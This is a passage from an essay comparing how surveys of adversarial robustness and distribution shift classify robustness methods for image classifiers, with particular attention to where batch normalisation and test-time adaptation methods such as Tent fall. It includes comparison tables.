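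These ceilings assume that future methods will fall on the same lines. Extra training data and newer architectures, especially vision transformers, moved networks somewhat above those lines. Combining adversarial training with VREx did not help, but that test used VREx to compare losses across attacks, and comparing losses across image sources might work better.

Some newer papers report accuracy under attack on shifted data. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) uses 20-step PGD to attack adversarially fine-tuned transformers on data with severe corruptions or natural shifts. Its method, SAFT, had the highest accuracy under attack for every shift, but testing with PGD alone can overstate robustness.

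### Are attacks an extreme form of distribution shift?

Researchers often describe adversarial examples as a kind of distribution shift. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026), a paper on choosing test inputs, uses the phrase "malicious distribution shifts". Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, call adversarial examples "perhaps the most extreme form" of distribution shift.

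Khaitan and Banerjee examine the connections in a network's fully connected layers. A connection with weight $w_{ij}$ and input $a_j$ contributes $w_{ij}a_j$ to the next unit. They mark the connection as significant if this contribution passes a threshold based on the unit's total input, and record how often each connection is significant for each class. They measure the separation between classes by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these frequencies, and treat greater separation as a sign of robustness.

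Average separation fell under distribution shift. For a ResNet-50, it was 0.227 on ImageNet and 0.078 on ImageNet-R. For a small CIFAR-10 network, it fell from 0.282 to 0.193 on CIFAR-10.1, a new test set meant to match the original, and to 0.116 on TinyImageNet images, which differ more from the original.

Khaitan and Banerjee ran no attacks, so their results don't show that attacks lie at the far end of this scale. A successful attack might not reduce separation at all. If an attacker made every dog image produce activations typical of cats, every cat image produce activations typical of ships, and so on, the classes would stay as far apart as before while accuracy fell to zero.

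Adversarial attacks are commonly described as a kind of distribution shift, and they formally meet the definition of covariate shift. This also explains why failures under attack and under other shifts can share a cause. Ordinary training reinforces patterns that predict the label, even when those patterns are fragile.

Robustness to one kind of change does not necessarily carry over to the other. Adversarial training lowered accuracy in fog, and CARD-Deck kept 83.5% accuracy under shift but almost none under attack. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) likewise points out that non-robust features are not necessarily fragile under other shifts. Attacks and other shifts do not fit on a single scale from mild to extreme, because attacks have an extreme effect on accuracy but usually change an image much less than fog does.

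Adversarial perturbation differs from a natural shift such as fog because an attacker chooses the input after seeing the network. The distribution of foggy images, $Q$, is the same whichever network a designer trains, but the distribution of attacked images, $Q(\theta)$, depends on the network's weights $\theta$. Foggy photographs from last winter are therefore a reasonable sample of next winter's fog, while images from attacks on an old network are a poor sample of the attacks a new network will face.

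Yin and colleagues found that PGD perturbations against an ordinary network were spread evenly across frequencies, while those against an adversarially trained network were concentrated in the low ones. Several defences had used JPEG compression to remove high frequencies, assuming that adversarial perturbations lie there. These defences failed because an ordinary network is also vulnerable at lower frequencies, where an attacker can search instead.

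## How do surveys classify the methods, and where do they place normalisation?

Surveys sort robustness methods by the type of shift, the research tradition, the stage of development or the way researchers measure the result. None of the general surveys compared here has normalisation as a main category. Surveys of test-time adaptation have one, but they differ on what belongs in it.

### By type of shift

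Karunanayake and colleagues divide distribution shifts into semantic shifts, in which new classes appear, and covariate shifts, in which familiar classes look different. Under covariate shift they list adversarial robustness, domain generalisation and the detection of sensory anomalies, such as readings from a damaged sensor. Their taxonomy has no category for normalisation layers.

They also order covariate shifts by how much the images change, from adversarial examples, which change least, to changes of style and then new domains. Khaitan and Banerjee put adversarial examples at the opposite end.

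The survey concentrates on attacks combined with new classes. For example, a cat-and-dog classifier may have a detector that should reject anything else, and an attacker can perturb a picture of a rabbit so that the detector accepts it. Karunanayake and colleagues cite work by Fort in which a one-step attack lowered one detector's score by about 57%. The score was the probability that the detector ranks a random familiar image above a random unfamiliar one.

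"Unified robustness" is their name for a single method that handles both attacked images of known classes and unaltered images of new classes. The term is narrower than it sounds. The scheme counts both attacks and fog as covariate shifts, so it has no separate category for a network that resists attacks on foggy images. The taxonomy is most useful for deciding whether a system should label an unusual input or reject it.

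*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) also separates covariate from semantic shift. It then divides the methods for covariate shift by what data the designer can obtain from the new distribution. Transfer learning uses labelled examples, domain adaptation uses unlabelled ones, and domain generalisation uses none. The scheme is practical because a designer usually knows which data are available. Recomputing the statistics of batch normalisation (BN) needs unlabelled images from the new distribution, so it counts as domain adaptation under this scheme.

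Their definition of semantic shift is less clear. Formally, it is any change in $P(y|x)$, but their examples all involve new classes, such as a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. A stock signal whose meaning reverses also changes $P(y|x)$, but it adds no new class. The two cases need different remedies, because a system can reject the fox as unfamiliar, while the stock signal looks exactly like the training data.

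Tamang and colleagues want one model to handle both kinds of shift, and write this aim as

$$\arg\min_f R_{\text{OOD}}(f)=\arg\min_f R_{\text{cov}}(f)+\arg\min_f R_{\text{sem}}(f) ,$$

where the three risks are the expected losses under any shift, covariate shift and semantic shift. The equation adds the two best models together, when it should minimise the sum of the two losses. If a model had a single weight, with losses $(w-1)^2$ and $(w-3)^2$, the equation would give $w=4$, but the total loss is lowest at $w=2$. The corrected version shows that handling both shifts may require a compromise.

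### By research tradition

*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) brings together three ways of testing language models. Researchers who study adversarial robustness alter a text to cause an error. Those who study domain generalisation test a model on a different kind of text from its training data, such as fiction instead of news. Those who study dataset bias build test sets that lack the misleading patterns found in the training data.

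For example, a model may have to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. The people who wrote the contradictory sentences for the training data often just added "no" or "never", so a model can learn to look for those words and ignore the other sentence. Such a model does worse on a test set where those words don't correlate with contradiction.

Li and colleagues treat all three as covariate shift, but show that they require different tests. An adversarial test needs access to the model and produces new examples for each model, so researchers report how often the attack succeeds and how many queries it takes. Tests for the other two use a fixed dataset and ordinary measures such as accuracy. Adversarial examples made on one model can also serve as a fixed test set for others.

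The traditions overlap, and the same work can accurately be placed in both. In 2017, Jia and Liang took a paragraph with a question about it and inserted a sentence that shared words with the question. Models tended to take their answer from the inserted sentence. Li and colleagues list the resulting dataset under dataset bias, because it breaks the link between matching words and correct answers. The taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists the same work as an attack, because someone changed the input to cause an error.

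This scheme classifies tests rather than defences, so it has no category for normalisation layers. It is useful for planning an evaluation because a model that passes the tests of one tradition can still fail those of another.

### By stage of the pipeline

The current edition of the NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks on predictive systems by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The goals are to make a system unavailable, to cause wrong outputs or to extract private information. The taxonomy lists adversarial perturbation as "evasion", in which an attacker with control over the input changes it after deployment to cause wrong outputs. In poisoning, an attacker alters the data or the model during training.

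Vassilev and colleagues name three classes of mitigation that have held up against evasion attacks: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Normalisation isn't among them, which is reasonable because few of the proposed repairs to batch normalisation have been tested against adaptive attacks. The taxonomy also excludes failures that don't involve an attacker, so it leaves out most uses of test-time normalisation.

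Separating attacks from natural changes can leave out useful methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images without using gradients. Data augmentation might help against blurring, whether deliberate or natural, but it is not one of the three classes of mitigation.

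Attacks through shared batches are harder to classify. They happen after deployment, like evasion, but the attacker doesn't alter the images that the network misclassifies. If the system uses Tent, the malicious inputs also act as training data, so the attack resembles poisoning even though the original training is over. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar risk in industrial plants, where operators retrain attack detectors on data collected during operation.

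Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in another survey called *Adversarial Machine Learning*, organise both attacks and defences by four stages: data collection, training, evaluation and deployment. They cite 253 works and connect the research to industrial standards and regulation, but exclude natural distribution shifts. Their stages would help a company decide which team is responsible for each check. But an attack and its defence often belong to different stages, since adversarial training happens long before the attack it is meant to resist. BN also crosses stages, because it learns its parameters and stores its statistics during training and applies them after deployment.

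Ben Braiek and Khomh use a related scheme that includes natural shifts. They sort remedies into data-centric methods such as augmentation, model-centric methods such as adversarial training, and post-training methods such as pruning and model repair. This grouping suits designers who want to know what they can still change. For example, someone with a finished network can start with the post-training methods.

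### By means of assessment

*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) divides the ways of measuring robustness mainly into verification, which it associates with deliberate attacks, and testing, which it associates with random corruptions.

In the 2024 version of the survey, Wang and colleagues relate each method to what it shows about the smallest perturbation that changes a prediction. Complete verification finds the exact size of this perturbation. Incomplete verification gives a lower bound, and an attack such as PGD gives an upper bound. If a verifier proves that an image is safe up to a radius of 0.2 and an attack succeeds at 0.5, the size of the smallest perturbation is between these values. Statistical verification estimates the probability of an error within a region, and benchmark testing measures accuracy on a set of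 altered images.

The survey wrongly treats every perturbation beyond the upper bound as one that changes the prediction. A successful attack at 0.5 shows only that one perturbation of that size causes an error. Many larger perturbations may be harmless, such as one that turns the image into another ordinary photograph of the same object.

Wang and colleagues group methods by the result they give. They class randomised smoothing as incomplete verification because, like other incomplete verifiers, it gives a lower bound on the radius at which a perturbation becomes harmful. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues groups methods by technique, and it lists smoothing separately from formal verification because smoothing works by sampling instead of analysing the network's layers. However, smoothing cannot certify an existing network that will run without the majority vote over noisy copies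 of the input.

The 2024 version mentions batch normalisation only once, as one of the layers that the verifier CNN-Cert can handle. It does not discuss whether batch normalisation makes networks more or less robust. The classification scheme is most useful for judging a claim of robustness, because it distinguishes a proof of robustness from a failed attack or a good average score.

### Surveys that give normalisation a class

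Test-time adaptation is the only area where surveys regularly give normalisation its own class. Four surveys each name this class differently and draw its boundary in a different place.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) groups normalisation methods under "Batch Normalization Calibration". Some of these methods replace the running statistics with those of a test batch or mix the two. The class also includes InstCal, which adds a module during training that learns how much weight to give each test image's own statistics. InstCal is therefore only partly a test-time method, because adding it to a finished network requires further training.

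*In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) uses a broader category, "Normalization Calibration", which includes both methods that train the scales and offsets and methods that change the statistics.

*Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) puts methods that change only the normalisation statistics in "normalization adaptation", and puts Tent in "model adaptation" because it trains parameters. The survey acknowledges that this separation is incomplete, since Tent also replaces the statistics.

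*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) puts both operations under "Normalization Layers", so Tent is back in the normalisation class.

The surveys classify Tent differently because some group methods by the layer they change and one groups them by the kind of change. Grouping by layer helps readers find the options for a network with BN. Grouping by the kind of change better shows how much computation and risk a method involves, since both are higher when a method trains parameters.

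### Five methods in eight schemes

The table places five methods in each scheme. An asterisk means the survey itself places the method or its general type, and the other entries follow from the survey's definitions. In the schemes of Li and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues, the entries show which tests or proofs apply to the method. Mixture BN gives clean and attacked images separate BN layers during training.

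| Scheme | PGD adversarial training | Randomised smoothing | AugMix | Mixture BN | Test-time replacement of BN statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karunanayake and colleagues | Adversarial robustness* | Adversarial robustness | Domain generalisation | Depends on purpose | Domain generalisation, loosely |
| Tamang and colleagues | No clear place | No clear place | Domain generalisation | Depends on purpose | Domain adaptation |
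| Li and colleagues | Adversarial robustness | Adversarial robustness | Domain generalisation | Depends on purpose | Domain generalisation |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Evasion mitigation* | Evasion mitigation* | Out of scope | Evasion mitigation, if used as a defence | Out of scope |
| Tekeste and colleagues | Training | Training and deployment | Out of scope | Training, if used as a defence | Out of scope |
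| Ben Braiek and Khomh | Model-centric* | Model-centric* | Data-centric* | Model-centric | Post-training |
| Wang and colleagues | Adversarial testing | Incomplete verification* | Benchmark testing | Adversarial or benchmark testing | Benchmark testing |
| Test-time adaptation surveys | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope | Normalisation class* |

Some differences between the surveys are only in scope. The security taxonomies omit AugMix because they cover attacks, not because anyone judged it ineffective.

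Ben Braiek and Khomh call adversarial training model-centric, but Vassilev and colleagues describe it as adding adversarial examples to the training data, which sounds data-centric. It is both, because the current model determines which examples are added. For the same reason, it fits poorly into the scheme of Tamang and colleagues, whose classes assume a fixed new distribution.

The entries for mixture BN depend on whether the designer keeps the batch normalisation layers used for clean examples, as in AdvProp, or those used for adversarial examples, as in a defence. Two trained networks with the same convolutional weights can therefore belong in different classes.

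Surveys vary most in how they classify test-time replacement of normalisation statistics. It counts as domain adaptation when methods are grouped by the data they need, and as post-training when they are grouped by when they act. Domain generalisation fits least well, because the method uses images from the new domain.

### Does normalisation resist a single class?

Surveys place normalisation in different classes, possibly because a normalisation layer is part of the architecture, affects training and can change at inference. A class based on only one of these facts would leave out the other two.

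The explanation is correct about the layer but less so about the methods, which fit easily into a scheme based on stages. Replacing BN with group normalisation is a choice of architecture, mixture BN changes training, and using new statistics changes inference. The layer itself is hard to place in a list of methods. The same is true of convolutional layers, which are also part of the architecture, change during training and can change again afterwards through fine-tuning or weight averaging, but nobody expects a survey to put everything that involves a convolution in one class.

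A few normalisation methods span both training and inference. InstCal and NOTE need a special module or layer during training so that the network can correct its statistics at inference. Randomised smoothing also spans both stages, since it adds noise in training and takes a vote at inference, so this isn't unique to normalisation.

A network can have separate parameters for clean and attacked images without using batch normalisation (BN). Rebuffi and colleagues got the same effect with two classification tokens in a transformer. BN differs in having running statistics, which anyone can recompute from unlabelled images without a gradient. This helps explain why surveys of test-time adaptation have a class for normalisation when the general surveys don't.

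The explanation also fails for schemes based on the type of shift or the research tradition, because they don't sort methods by where or when they act. Mixture BN is hard to place in these schemes because it can serve two purposes.

Recording three separate facts about each method avoids most of these problems:

| Method | Normalisation layer | In training | At inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group normalisation | Group | One set of scales and offsets | No change |
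| AdvProp | Batch | Separate layers for clean and attacked images | Clean set |
| Split BN | Batch | Separate layers for clean and attacked images | Attacked set |
| Test-time replacement | Batch | No change | New statistics |
| Tent | Batch, in its standard code | No change | New statistics, scales and offsets |

The three facts are linked, because the normalisation layer limits what can change later. *Bag of Tricks for Fully Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), an experimental comparison, treats architecture and normalisation together for this reason. It tested adaptation on a ResNet-50 with BN, a ResNet-50 with group normalisation and a vision transformer with layer normalisation. The two networks without BN were more stable and lost less accuracy with smaller batches. A fourth network, a ResNet-50 with batch renormalisation, combined each test batch's statistics with a moving average over earlier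 test batches, and did better than the ResNet-50 with ordinary BN.
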